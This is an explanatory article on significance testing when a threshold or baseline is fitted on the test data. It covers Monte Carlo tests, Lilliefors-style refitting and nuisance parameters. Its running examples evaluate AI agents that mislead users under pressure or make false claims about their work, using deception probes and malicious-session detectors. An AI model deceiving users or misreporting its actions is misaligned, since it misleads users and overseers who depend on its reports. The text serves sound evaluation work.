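# Significance tests when a threshold or baseline was fitted on the same data

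## What a significance test assumes about its threshold and baseline

A significance test is a way to judge whether a result is larger than chance alone would plausibly produce. It compares the result with the range of results expected if there were no real effect, and expresses the comparison as a single number, the p-value.

Many significance tests use a threshold, the score above which something counts as a detection, or a baseline, the performance with which the researcher compares the result. The usual calculation treats both as fixed in advance. If either was fitted on the same data used for the test, the p-value can be too large or too small.

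### A small evaluation

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an AI agent misleads its users more often under pressure. A detector scores 200 transcripts of the agent working under pressure and flags any that score above a threshold. The laboratory knows from long experience that the detector flags 5% of this agent's transcripts when there is no pressure, and it uses that rate as the baseline. The detector flags 17 of the 200 transcripts, or 8.5%.

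The null hypothesis is the claim under test that there is no effect. Here it holds that pressure changes nothing, so each transcript has a 5% chance of a flag. The test statistic is the number that the test computes from the data, in this case the count of 17. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one. With 200 independent transcripts and a 5% chance each, the expected count is 10, and 17 or more flags turn up 2.4% of the time. So p is 0.024. (This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, a common misreading.)

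Before looking at the data, the laboratory picks a nominal level, which is the false positive rate the test is meant to have. At a nominal level of 5%, it rejects the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less, which here means 16 or more flags. The actual level is the rate at which the test rejects a true null hypothesis. Here it is 4.4%, because 16 or more flags occur by chance that often. A test is conservative if its actual level is below the nominal level and liberal if it is above. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect that exists. If pressure doubled the flag rate to 10%, this test would detect the increase about 86% of the time.

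Real detectors can be very sensitive to the threshold. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to spot agents that make false claims about what they have done. At a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 7 of 37 transcripts containing such claims. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. However, the false alarm rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per transcript. Transcripts in the benchmark average 16 turns, and one high-scoring turn is enough to flag a transcript, so a 5% rate per turn can mean a much higher rate per honest transcript. Using 5% as the baseline for a count of flagged transcripts could therefore show an apparent effect even when every agent is honest.

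The cleanest way to get a threshold is to set it on other data and not change it afterwards. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) does this for a neural network that searches radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial technology. It sets the threshold so that 99% of 10,800 signal-free samples fall below it, and fixes it before scoring any of the test signals. Of 300 separate control images with no signal, 4 (1.3%) exceeded the threshold, which is consistent with the intended 1%. However, the 95% confidence interval extends to 3.4%, so 300 images are too few to rule out a rate three times the intended one.

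### The Monte Carlo test

For a count of flags, a textbook formula gives the p-value. For many other statistics, such as the highest score anywhere in a long transcript, no convenient formula exists. A Monte Carlo test replaces the formula with simulation. Dufour (2006), in *Monte Carlo tests with nuisance parameters*, traces the idea to Meyer Dwass in 1957 and George Barnard in 1963. It works as follows:

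1. Compute the test statistic on the real data.
2. Simulate B datasets in which the null hypothesis is true, and compute the same statistic on each.
3. Count the simulated statistics that are at least as large as the observed one, and set

p = (1 + number of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

In the example, each simulated dataset has 200 random draws, each with a 5% chance of a flag, and the statistic is the number of flags. About 24 of 999 such datasets would have at least 17 flags, which gives p = (24 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.025, close to the value from the formula.

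This works because, if the null hypothesis is true, the observed statistic comes from the same process as the B simulated ones. When all of them are ranked from largest to smallest, the observed statistic is therefore equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places. The p-value is its place divided by B + 1, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is 5%. Most of the later problems arise where this argument fails.

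Formally, the observed and simulated statistics must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but Dufour shows that the proof does not require independence. It can therefore also apply to permutation tests, whose statistics depend on one another because they come from reshuffling the labels on one set of observations.

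B need not be large. With B = 19, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, and the test rejects at the 5% level only when the observed statistic exceeds all 19 simulated ones. Under the null hypothesis this happens with probability exactly 1/20, so the test is exact, meaning that its actual level equals its nominal level without approximation or large samples. In general, the probability of a p-value at or below a level α is the whole-number part of α(B + 1), divided by B + 1. People therefore often use 19, 99 or 999 simulations, which make α(B + 1) a whole number when α is 5%. With B = 50, the test is still valid, but its actual level drops to 2/51, or 3.9%.

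Simulated counts of flags often tie with the observed count. The formula treats a tied simulation as at least as extreme as the observed result, which makes the test conservative. Dufour makes the test exact again by breaking ties at random.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that a test rejects too often if it leaves out the 1 in the numerator and uses the plain fraction of simulated statistics that are larger than the observed one. With 20 simulations and a 5% level, such a test rejects when at most one simulated statistic is larger. Under the null hypothesis, the observed statistic is equally likely to have any of 21 ranks, and the test rejects for two of them, so the actual level is 9.5%. The plain fraction can also equal zero, and a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple testing. In a study of 30,000 genes with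 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect.

More simulations increase power and make the result depend less on the random numbers. Marriott (1979), in *Barnard's Monte Carlo Tests*, describes the boundary between significant and non-significant results as "blurred", because the same data can fall on either side of it depending on the random numbers. For the 17 flags with B = 19, the chance that all 19 simulations stay below 17 is 63%, so more than a third of laboratories with exactly these data would fail to reject. With B = 999, practically all of them would reject.

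The number of simulations needed depends on the test's level and statistic. In an experiment on a powerful test at the 1% level, Davidson and MacKinnon, in *Bootstrap Tests*, found that using only 99 simulations cut the rate of correct rejections from 62% to 50%. Based on their results, keeping the loss of power below about one percentage point takes roughly 399 simulations at the 5% level and 1,499 at the 1% level. Akahira and Takeuchi (2003), in *On the loss of power of a test based on simulation*, arrive at only about 100 for the 5% level, using an approximation for normally distributed statistics. The larger numbers are safer when simulation takes little compute, but if each simulated dataset requires running a language model again, using 399 simulations instead of 100 can add a lot of compute. The choice among these numbers affects power but does not inflate the false positive rate.

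### When the null hypothesis leaves something unknown

All of this relied on knowing that the baseline is 5%. More often the laboratory has only an estimate from a limited number of unpressured transcripts, and the true rate might be 4% or 7%. The true rate is then a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that the test isn't about but that affects the distribution of the test statistic. The null hypothesis is still that pressure changes nothing, but it now allows a different distribution for the count of flags at each possible baseline rate. Statisticians call such a null hypothesis composite.

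This breaks the first step of the ranking argument. Howes (2023) points out in *Markov chain Monte Carlo Significance tests* that a simulation has to draw from one member of the family, and if a different member produced the observed data, the observed and simulated statistics are no longer exchangeable. Suppose the laboratory simulates at 5% when the true rate is 7%. Sixteen or more flags then turn up about a third of the time even if pressure has no effect, so a test with a nominal level of 5% has an actual level of about 33%. If the true rate is 4%, the actual level is below 1%. The actual level can therefore be too high or too low, and running more simulations does not help because they all come from the same wrong distribution.

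Some test statistics avoid this problem because they are pivotal, meaning that their distribution under the null hypothesis is the same whatever the nuisance parameters are. Davidson and MacKinnon (2005), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, give the example of a test for whether successive errors in a standard regression model are correlated. The statistic is a ratio built from the model's residuals, and the unknown size of the errors cancels out. The analyst can therefore simulate with errors of any size and still get an exact test. A count of flags is not pivotal, because its distribution depends on the baseline rate.

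For statistics that are not pivotal, Dufour requires the false positive rate to be no higher than the nominal level for every value of the nuisance parameters that the null hypothesis allows. One way to meet this requirement is to compute the p-value at all those values and use the largest, though the resulting test may be conservative. A more common method, which takes less computation, is to estimate the unknown parameters from the data and simulate as if the estimates were true. This is usually an approximation, and its quality varies considerably from problem to problem.

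### Two errors in opposite directions

Estimating the threshold or baseline from the data adds another difficulty, because the estimate and the test statistic are then computed from the same observations. The effect on the p-value depends on the purpose of the estimation.

The first case is an analyst who fits the null model to the data. Suppose the laboratory wants to check whether the detector's scores follow a bell curve, and it sets the curve's centre and width from those same scores. The fitted curve is closer to the data than a curve chosen in advance would be, but the standard tables assume the curve was chosen in advance. The p-value is therefore too large, and the test misses real departures from the bell curve. The Lilliefors test, which checks for bell-shaped data and allows for the fitting, is the classic correction. The same problem arises if the sample used to set a baseline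 includes the pressured transcripts. In the extreme case, where the laboratory computes the baseline from the 200 pressured transcripts alone, the baseline and the observed rate are both 8.5%, and the test cannot detect an effect of any size.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) comes close to that extreme. It compares detectors of malicious behaviour in sessions with AI agents, and sets each detector's threshold on the same sessions it uses for the evaluation. For a 5% ceiling on false positives, the threshold is the 57th-highest score among 1,140 negative sessions, and the detector flags only sessions that score strictly above it. At most 56 of the 1,140 can therefore be false positives, so the ceiling holds by arithmetic and those sessions are not evidence that the detector meets it. The threshold may still be fine, because by the ranking argument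 a new negative session from the same source has a 57 in 1,141 chance (5.0%) of scoring above it. Checking that requires fresh sessions, just as the astronomy study used 300 control images for its check.

The opposite error comes from choosing a threshold because it shows the biggest effect. Suppose the laboratory has transcripts with and without pressure, tries many thresholds, and reports the one at which the two flag rates differ most. Even if pressure does nothing, the rates will differ a little by chance at almost every threshold, and by more at some than at others. The search picks the largest of these differences. A test designed for a single threshold fixed in advance compares it with the differences chance would usually produce at one threshold, so the p-value is too small. This can happen even if the evaluator wasn't looking for a significant result. Picking the threshold that best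 separates the two groups is a normal step in building a classifier, and it has the same consequence if the significance test then uses the same transcripts. The size of the distortion depends on how large the maximum difference over all the thresholds the evaluator could have chosen tends to be by chance.

Both errors break exchangeability because the observed statistic is computed after a fitting or search step that is not repeated for the reference statistics. Fitting the null model minimizes the discrepancy, while searching for an effect maximizes it.

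The first error can do harm in safety work, even though conservative tests raise few false alarms. A p-value that is too large helps a developer who hopes to report that pressure does not make its agent deceptive. A single evaluation can also easily contain both errors, with a baseline drawn partly from the data under test and a threshold chosen for the contrast it produces. The two errors then bias the p-value in opposite directions, and the reported value does not show which bias is larger.

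## Refitting the model on every simulated dataset

An analyst who fits a bell curve to a set of scores and then checks the fit against standard tables gets a p-value that is too large. Statisticians have had a correction for this since the 1960s, and it now works, exactly or approximately, for most models that a computer can fit and simulate.

### The Lilliefors test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures how far a sample departs from a given distribution. At every value x, it compares the share of observations at or below x with the share expected under the distribution, and the statistic is the largest difference. If 40% of a detector's scores are at or below 0.3 and the expected share under a bell curve is 34%, the statistic is at least six percentage points.

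The standard tables list how large the difference must be before chance becomes an implausible explanation. One table covers every continuous distribution if the analyst specified the whole distribution, including its mean and variance, without using the sample. Lilliefors (1967) warned that the tables are not valid once the analyst estimates a parameter from the sample, and published a new table for bell curves with an estimated mean and variance. The values came from simulation, which involves drawing many samples from a bell curve, estimating the mean and variance of each, measuring each sample's largest difference from the curve with those estimates, and recording the value that only 5% of samples exceed.

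Such a table is valid only for the distribution, sample sizes and estimators used to simulate it. According to StatsRef, an online statistics reference, the simulated values cover samples of 3 to 30 observations and use the variance with n − 1 in the denominator. Molin and Abdi (1998) later simulated new tables for the same test in *New Tables and numerical approximation for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov/Lillierfors/Van Soest test of normality*. For most other models nobody has published a table, so the analyst has to run the simulation.

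### The algorithm and a common mistake

The general procedure is the refitted Monte Carlo test, also called a parametric bootstrap test:

1. Fit the null model to the real data.
2. Compute the test statistic from the real data and the fitted model.
3. Simulate a dataset of the same size from the fitted model.
4. Fit the null model again, this time to the simulated dataset, with the same estimator.
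5. Compute the test statistic from the simulated dataset and the model fitted to it in step 4.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are B simulated statistics.
7. Rank the observed statistic among them and compute the p-value as in the basic Monte Carlo test.

Step 4 is easy to leave out. The analyst then simulates from the fitted model correctly, but compares every simulated dataset with the curve fitted to the real data. The real data are close to that curve partly because the analyst fitted it to them. The simulated datasets came from the same curve, but the analyst hasn't refitted it to each of them, so their statistics are too large and the observed statistic looks unremarkable.

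Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2009), in *On Approximating the Distributions of Goodness-of-Fit Test Statistics*, measured the effect of not refitting. They simulated samples of 10 to 5,000 observations from a bell curve and computed four statistics for each, once with refitting and once without. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference from the curve, and the Kuiper statistic adds the largest difference above the curve to the largest one below. The Cramér–von Mises and Anderson-Darling statistics add up squared differences along the whole curve, and Anderson-Darling gives extra weight to the tails. The table gives their 5% critical values, which a statistic must exceed for the test to reject at the 5% level. Each value comes from 10,000 simulated samples.

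| Statistic | 10 observations, refitted | 10 observations, not refitted | 5,000 observations, refitted | 5,000 observations, not refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.86 | 1.35 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| Kuiper | 1.46 | 1.73 | 1.51 | 1.74 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Anderson-Darling | 0.74 | 2.77 | 0.76 | 2.51 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov values are scaled by roughly the square root of the sample size, so with 5,000 observations, the critical value of 0.91 corresponds to a largest difference of 1.3 percentage points, and 1.36 corresponds to 1.9 points. Running 10,000 simulations without refitting gives nearly the same critical values as the standard tables for a fully specified curve, which Lilliefors warned against using when the curve is fitted to the data.

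Refitting can change a test's conclusion. *Bootstrap Confidence Bands and Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Simulation Input/Output Modelling* (Cheng, 2015) lists the number of seconds that 47 vehicles took to pay at a toll booth on the old Severn bridge in the United Kingdom. The times are visibly skewed, with 44 between 3.1 and 8.2 seconds and the other three above 10. The Anderson-Darling statistic for a fitted bell curve is 1.11. The 5% critical values that Capasso and colleagues give for samples of 50 are 0.76 with refitting and 2.54 without, so an analyst would reject the bell curve only if they refitted it to every simulated dataset.

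### How much fitting changes a flag rate

The table shows that the problem persists in large samples, where the estimates are accurate but the analyst still cannot treat them as known. A flag rate is simple enough that we can work out the reason by hand.

Suppose a laboratory has scores from n transcripts and believes that they follow a bell curve. It computes the mean m and the standard deviation s of the scores, and flags every transcript that scores above m + 1.645s. A bell curve has 5% of its area above that point, so the laboratory tests whether the observed flag rate differs from 5%. (This is a test of whether the upper tail has the shape of a bell curve. It does not test whether pressure or anything else has shifted the scores, because a shift of all the scores would move the threshold with them.)

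If the threshold were fixed at the true mean plus 1.645 true standard deviations, each transcript would have a 5% chance of being flagged. The variance of the flag rate would then follow the usual binomial formula, 0.05 × 0.95/n = 0.0475/n.

The fitted threshold moves with the sample. Let d be the error in the mean, measured in true standard deviations, and let e be the relative error in the standard deviation, so that e = 0.02 means that s is 2% too large. Together they raise the threshold by about d + 1.645e standard deviations. The height of the standard bell curve at 1.645 is 0.1031, so each small rise in the threshold lowers the flag rate by 0.1031 times the rise. This gives

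flag rate with fitted threshold ≈ flag rate with fixed threshold − 0.1031d − 0.1696e

where 0.1696 is 0.1031 × 1.645.

Estimating the mean and spread from the same sample adds two sources of noise but makes the flag rate less variable, because both estimates are correlated with the flag rate at the fixed threshold. A sample that happens to contain many high scores also has a high mean and a large spread, so the fitted threshold rises and removes some of the surplus flags.

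For the mean, d has variance 1/n, so 0.1031d has variance 0.1031²/n = 0.0106/n. The covariance between d and the flag rate at the fixed threshold is 0.1031/n, where 0.1031 is the average standardized score when unflagged scores count as zero. For a bell curve, this average equals the curve's height at the threshold. The covariance between 0.1031d and the flag rate is therefore also 0.0106/n. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so fitting the mean changes the variance by 0.0106/n − 2 × 0.0106/n = −0.0106/n.

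For the spread, the variance of e is about 1/(2n), so the term 0.1696e has a variance of 0.1696²/(2n) = 0.0144/n. Its covariance with the flag rate at the fixed threshold is also 0.0144/n, and the same arithmetic gives a change of −0.0144/n. The mean and standard deviation of a sample from a bell curve are independent, so there is no further term, and the total is

variance of the flag rate ≈ (0.0475 − 0.0106 − 0.0144)/n = 0.0225/n

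This is less than half of what the binomial formula gives. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the flag rate is more than 1.96 binomial standard deviations from 5%. The true standard deviation is only 69% as large, so the flag rate has to be more than 2.85 true standard deviations from 5% for the test to reject. In large samples this happens by chance about 0.4% of the time, which is the test's actual level. If only the mean were fitted and the spread were known, the actual level would be 2.6%.

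A larger sample does not help, because the sample size n divides every term and cancels from the ratio. The estimates and the flag rate become more accurate at the same speed. A test on a million transcripts is sensitive to much smaller departures from 5%, and the small error in the threshold is still large compared with them.

For 200 transcripts, the expected number of flags is 10. The standard deviation is 3.1 flags by the binomial formula, but 2.1 once the calculation accounts for fitting the threshold. If 15 transcripts exceed the fitted threshold, the two-sided p-value is about 0.10 with the binomial standard deviation and 0.02 with the corrected one. A Monte Carlo test that doesn't refit the threshold gives the binomial p-value. Refitting it on every simulated dataset gives approximately the corrected p-value without the algebra, because the simulation then repeats the fitting done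 on the real data.

The calculation also explains the Kolmogorov-Smirnov values. At the middle of the bell curve, the difference between the observed and predicted shares has a variance of 0.25/n if the curve is fixed, and 0.25/n − 0.159/n = 0.091/n if the analyst fitted it. A critical value of 1.36/√n is 2.7 standard deviations away for a fixed curve but 4.5 for a fitted one, so a sample from a real bell curve will almost never reach it when the curve is fitted.

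### When refitting is exact

Refitting gives an exact test for the normal distribution, though not in every case. The proof covers every location-scale family, which is a set of distributions with the same shape that differ only in where they are centred and how far they are stretched. Cheng lists the normal, exponential, logistic and extreme value distributions as examples, and the Weibull distribution after a transformation.

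Each observation in such a family has the form Yᵢ = μ + σXᵢ. Here μ is the unknown location, σ is the unknown scale, and Xᵢ is a draw from a distribution that the analyst knows completely. Let m(Y) and s(Y) be the estimates of location and scale. They are equivariant if they follow any change of units:

m(a + bY) = a + b·m(Y) and s(a + bY) = b·s(Y), for any a and any positive b

The mean and standard deviation of a set of temperatures are equivariant under conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. So are the median and interquartile range, and so are maximum likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. An estimator that pulls the mean towards a fixed value, or never lets the spread fall below 0.1, is not equivariant.

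Now standardize the data with the estimates:

(Yᵢ − m(Y))/s(Y) = (μ + σXᵢ − μ − σ·m(X))/(σ·s(X)) = (Xᵢ − m(X))/s(X)

Both unknowns have cancelled, so any test statistic computed only from these standardized values is pivotal. The four statistics in the table are pivotal for this reason. So is the number of flags, because a score exceeds m + 1.645s exactly when its standardized value exceeds 1.645.

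A simulated dataset has the form Y*ᵢ = m(Y) + s(Y)·X*ᵢ, with fresh draws X*ᵢ. After the refit, its standardized values are (X*ᵢ − m(X*))/s(X*), by the same cancellation. They have the same distribution as the standardized real data and depend only on the fresh draws, so the simulated statistics are independent of the observed one and of each other. The observed and simulated statistics are therefore exchangeable, and the ranking argument for the basic Monte Carlo test applies without change. The test is exact for any sample size and for as few as 19 simulations at the 5% level. (A count of flags can tie with the simulated counts, so it also needs random tie-breaking.)

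This argument fails without the refit, because the standardized values of the simulated data would then be the raw draws X*ᵢ, which do not have the same distribution as (Xᵢ − m(X))/s(X).

Cheng proves the result for maximum likelihood estimates by putting the same underlying random numbers through the true model and the fitted one, and showing that both give the same standardized values. Capasso and colleagues point out that, for a location-scale family, the analyst can therefore simulate from any location and scale, such as 0 and 1, as long as the model is still refitted to each simulated dataset. For the same reason, one table of critical values per sample size was enough for every normal distribution.

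The test is exact only for the null hypothesis it simulates. It rejects 5% of the time if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, but it can reject much more often if the scores have heavier tails, or if several transcripts come from the same task and resemble each other. The laboratory shouldn't read those extra rejections as evidence of deception.

### Models with a shape parameter

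Many models have parameters that change the shape of the distribution. The gamma distribution, often used for waiting times, is strongly skewed when its shape parameter is small and close to a bell curve when it is large. Standardizing does not remove such a parameter, so the distribution of the test statistic can depend on its true value. Refitting still matters for these models. Capasso and colleagues repeated their comparison with two such families, the beta and the generalized extreme value distributions, and again got clearly different critical values with and without refitting. But even with refitting, the test is generally only approximate, because the simulations use an estimated shape instead of the true one.

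Stute, Manteiga and Quindimil (1993), in *Bootstrap based goodness-of-fit-tests*, proved that the simulated distribution of the statistic approaches the true one with probability one as the sample grows. Their result covers tests that compare independent observations with a fitted distribution, provided that the estimator converges to the true parameter and the distribution changes smoothly with the parameter.

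Genest and Rémillard (2008), in *Validity of the parametric bootstrap for goodness-of-fit testing in semiparametric models*, extended the 1993 theorem to data that the analyst constructs from the original measurements. Their main case is the copula, a model of how several quantities depend on one another that does not specify their individual distributions. To test a copula, the analyst first replaces each measurement with its rank in the sample. The 1993 theorem did not cover ranks, which depend on one another because one observation cannot move up without moving another down.

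Their proof also shows what the refit contributes. For a large sample, let E be the chance difference between the data and the true model, D the error in the estimated parameters, and S the amount by which the model's predictions change when the parameters change. The test statistic is then a function of

- E − S·D for the real data
- E* − S·D* for a simulated dataset with refitting, where E* and D* are new and independent but have the same joint distribution as E and D
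- E* for a simulated dataset without refitting

The flag-rate calculation is an example of this. Leaving out the term S·D*, which is the movement of the threshold, makes the variance 0.0475/n instead of 0.0225/n.

Simulating from the parameters estimated on the real data, instead of the true ones, shifts each simulated dataset a little. It also shifts the refitted parameters by the same amount, so the two shifts cancel when the test compares each dataset with its own fit. This requires the estimator to be regular, which roughly means that when the true parameter moves slightly, the estimate moves by the same amount on average. The theorem also requires that different parameter values give different distributions, that the probability density has well-behaved first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and that the true value is not on the edge of its permitted range, as a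 flag rate of exactly zero would be.

Some models are easy to simulate but have no formula for the distribution they predict. For these, Genest and Rémillard use a two-level version of the test. Each time the analyst fits the model, whether to the real data or to a simulated dataset, they draw a second sample from the fitted model and use it in place of the missing formula. The second sample only needs to be a fixed multiple of the size of the data, because the noise it adds affects the observed and simulated statistics alike.

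Other work extends the test to data collected over time. Rémillard (2011), in *Validity of the Parametric Bootstrap for Goodness-of-Fit Testing in Dynamic Models*, covers several families of time-series models, including models that switch between regimes. Mahdi and McLeod (2016), in *Improved Multivariate Portmanteau Test*, test whether the errors of a model fitted to several series at once are still correlated over time. They also derive a large-sample formula that allows for fitting by subtracting one degree of freedom for each fitted parameter. But the formula becomes accurate so slowly that they recommend the Monte Carlo test unless the series is very long.

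None of these theorems gives a required sample size. Cheng puts the general error at the order of 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as much data. In practice the error is sometimes much smaller than that rate suggests. For the gamma distribution, the 10% critical value of the Anderson-Darling statistic falls only from 0.657 to 0.631 as the shape parameter goes from 1 to infinity, so an error in the estimated shape has little effect on the critical value. For the toll booth times, the statistic for a fitted gamma distribution is 0.497, below the refitted test's critical value of 0.631, so the test does not reject the gamma distribution, though it rejects the bell curve. If the critical value depends more strongly on the unknown parameter, the analyst may need a second layer of simulation (a double bootstrap) or the largest p-value over all plausible parameter values (a maximized Monte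 Carlo test).

### Using the same estimator throughout

The analyst has to treat the simulated datasets exactly like the real one, using the same estimator, any rule for removing outliers, and even small details such as whether the variance formula divides by n or n − 1.

Even two sensible estimators can give quite different results. Suppose the spread of the scores is known, and the laboratory sets its threshold at the median plus 1.645 standard deviations instead of using the mean. A surplus of very high scores moves the median less than the mean, so the threshold corrects less for them. The median is also a noisier estimate. The same calculation as before gives a variance of about 0.0513/n for the flag rate, compared with 0.0369/n for the mean and 0.0475/n for a fixed threshold. The binomial test would then have an actual level of 5.9%, so fitting the null model does not always make a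 test conservative. It does so reliably only when the estimator uses the data efficiently, as the mean does for a bell curve.

Using different estimators on the real and simulated data is worse. If the laboratory uses the median on the real data and the mean in the simulations, a test with a nominal level of 5% has an actual level of about 10%. If it swaps the estimators, the actual level is about 2%. A refitted test that uses the same estimator in both places has the correct level, whether that estimator is the mean or the median.

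### When some of the fits fail

When fitting a complicated model, the algorithm may stop without reaching a solution or return a spread of zero. Some failures are likely across hundreds of simulated datasets, and software may drop the failed fits without a warning.

Dropping simulated datasets on which the fit fails is harmless if the real data were treated the same way, with the same starting values, the same number of attempts, and no test if the fit failed. The observed statistic is then compared only with statistics from datasets that passed the same filter. In practice, an analyst whose model fails on the real data will usually try other settings until it works, but will not do this for 999 simulated datasets. If the datasets that are hard to fit also tend to have large statistics, dropping them removes part of the upper tail and makes the p-value too small.

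The best solution is to code the whole sequence of fitting attempts and run it on every simulated dataset. If some fits still fail, counting each failure as at least as extreme as the observed result gives an upper limit for the p-value. Suppose 40 of 999 simulations fail and 20 of the rest reach the observed statistic. Dropping the failures gives p = 21/960 = 0.022, and counting them as extreme gives p = 61/1,000 = 0.061. At the 5% level, the conclusion depends on how the failures are counted, so the laboratory has to find out why they occurred.

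### Stopping early

Refitting multiplies the computing time of a test, because every simulation includes a full fit. Stopping as soon as the answer looks clear would save time, but the early simulations can be weaker evidence than they seem. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, describe an analyst who plans 1,000 simulations and notices that none of the first 30 reaches the observed statistic. If the p-value from unlimited simulations were 0.05, this would still happen 21% of the time.

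Stopping whenever the p-value is low also raises the false positive rate. For example, an analyst might reject if none of the first 19 simulations reaches the observed statistic, and otherwise continue to 39 simulations and reject if at most one reaches it. Each rule alone has an actual level of 5%, but together they reject a true null hypothesis 6.2% of the time, and more checks would raise the rate further.

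The laboratory can validly stop early if it fixes in advance the number of simulated statistics, say ten, that must reach the observed one before the simulation ends. If the tenth arrives at simulation L, the p-value is 10/L. If the laboratory reaches its maximum of B simulations first, it uses the ordinary formula. The p-value is 0.05 or less only if fewer than ten of the first 199 simulated statistics reach the observed one, which puts the observed statistic among the ten largest of 200. Under the null hypothesis, the ranking argument gives this a probability of 10/200, or exactly 5%.

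The procedure saves the most simulations when the result is far from significant. If about half of the simulated statistics exceed the observed one, it stops after about 20 simulations instead of 999. A clearly significant result needs all 999, unless the laboratory only needs a decision at the 5% level, in which case 199 are enough.

Even with a large fixed number of simulations, the computed p-value can fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. Stoepker and Castro give the example of a dataset for which unlimited simulations would give p = 0.06. With 1,000 simulations, there is a 7.8% chance that the computed p-value falls below 0.05 and the test rejects. They consider this unacceptable in many settings. The test is still exact, because it sometimes fails to reject for datasets whose p-value would be just below 0.05, and the two kinds of error balance on average. But that balance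 doesn't help a laboratory with a single borderline result. Stoepker and Castro therefore propose a method that updates the estimated p-value after every simulation and whose guarantees hold whenever the analyst decides to stop.

MATLAB's function for the Lilliefors test, *lillietest* (MathWorks, 2006), takes a simpler approach and can keep simulating until the standard error of the p-value is below a tolerance the user sets. For a p-value near 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.001, this takes about 47,500 simulations. That is practical for a bell curve, where each refit only requires a mean and a standard deviation, but not for a model that takes minutes to fit.

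For models outside the location-scale families, even a very precise p-value can be slightly wrong when the sample is small. Stoepker and Castro note that when the simulations come from estimated parameters, the observed and simulated statistics may be exchangeable only in the limit of large samples.

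## When the result depends on the unknown true parameters

Refitting gives an exact test when the unknown parameters cancel out of the test statistic, as the mean and spread of a normal distribution do. For most other statistics they don't cancel, so the analyst needs the statistic's distribution at the true parameter values but can only simulate it at the estimated ones. The difference between these two distributions is often small and shrinks as the sample grows. In some problems it never shrinks, and the analyst needs a different test.

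### When the estimate is close enough

Dufour gives a condition under which simulating at the estimate works in large samples. Let θ₀ be the true parameter value, and let F(x | θ) be the probability that the statistic is at most x when the parameter equals θ. The condition has two parts:

- The estimate converges to θ₀ as the sample grows.
- F changes continuously with θ near θ₀. For any tolerance, such as one percentage point, there is a distance δ such that F(x | θ) is within the tolerance of F(x | θ₀) whenever θ is within δ of θ₀. The same δ must work for all large samples, at the values of x that the statistic is likely to take.

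In a large enough sample, the estimate is almost certainly within δ of θ₀, so the simulated distribution is close to the distribution under θ₀. Dufour's proof keeps the number of simulations fixed, so it applies to a test with only 19 simulations.

It can be hard to find one δ that works for all large samples, because the distribution may change over a range of θ that narrows as the sample grows. If that range narrows as fast as the estimation error, the estimate never becomes accurate enough. This can happen at the edge of a parameter's permitted range, and Dufour cites a proof by Andrews (2000) that the bootstrap can fail there.

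### A variance near zero

Suppose a laboratory runs an agent several times on each of many tasks, with and without pressure, to test whether pressure makes the agent's scores more uneven across tasks. For each condition, it takes the variance of the tasks' average scores and subtracts the part due to run-to-run noise. Chance can make the result negative, which is impossible for a true variance, so the laboratory replaces negative estimates with zero. The test statistic is the estimate with pressure minus the estimate without it.

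The nuisance parameter is the variance between tasks, which is the same in both conditions under the null hypothesis. The laboratory estimates it by averaging the two estimates from before the replacement, again using zero if the average is negative. For simplicity, we assume that the two original estimates are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, which we use as the unit.

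If the true common variance is zero, the laboratory replaces about half of its estimates with zero, and the difference exceeds 1.43 units 5% of the time. If the true variance is many units above zero, the laboratory almost never replaces an estimate, and the 5% critical value is 2.33. But when the true variance is zero, the common estimate is positive in half of all samples, by 0.56 units on average. A laboratory that gets an estimate of 0.5 and simulates with that value finds a critical value of 1.76 instead of the correct 1.43. Averaged over all samples, the refitted test has an actual level of about 2.4% at a nominal level of 5%.

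Adding tasks does not help if the true variance is zero. The unit becomes smaller, but the error in the common estimate still averages 0.56 units when it is positive. If the true variance is positive, adding tasks will eventually put it many units from zero and make the test accurate, though that may take more tasks than the laboratory has.

Success rates near zero cause a similar problem. If an attack succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, 37% of samples of 200 attempts contain no successes. The estimated rate is then zero, so every dataset simulated from it also contains no successes.

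The error can also make a test liberal. *Higher-order accuracy of multiscale-double bootstrap for testing regions* (2013) studies null hypotheses that confine two parameters to a cone-shaped region. One of the tests in the paper, a simple bootstrap, simulates around the observed result and uses the share of simulations inside the cone as the p-value. At a nominal level of 5%, this test rejects 13.4% of the time when the true parameters are at the cone's tip, 6.7% when they are one unit along from the tip, and 5.0% when they are three units along.

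Mediation analysis has a discontinuity in the middle of the parameter range. It tests whether a cause affects an outcome through an intermediate variable. The mediated effect is the product of two coefficients, one for each link, so the null hypothesis is true if either is zero. The error in the estimated product is of order 1/√n if only one coefficient is zero, but of order 1/n if both are. In simulations with 200 observations, *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (2023) found that bootstrap p-values were too large when both coefficients were zero.

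### Statistics that ignore the fitted model

A test can also stay conservative in large samples when there is no boundary or discontinuity. Suppose a laboratory fits a bell curve to its detector's scores and uses the share of transcripts scoring above a fixed threshold of 0.8 as its test statistic. It simulates datasets from the fitted curve and computes the same share for each. Refitting the curve to each simulated dataset wouldn't change the result, because the share doesn't depend on the fitted curve.

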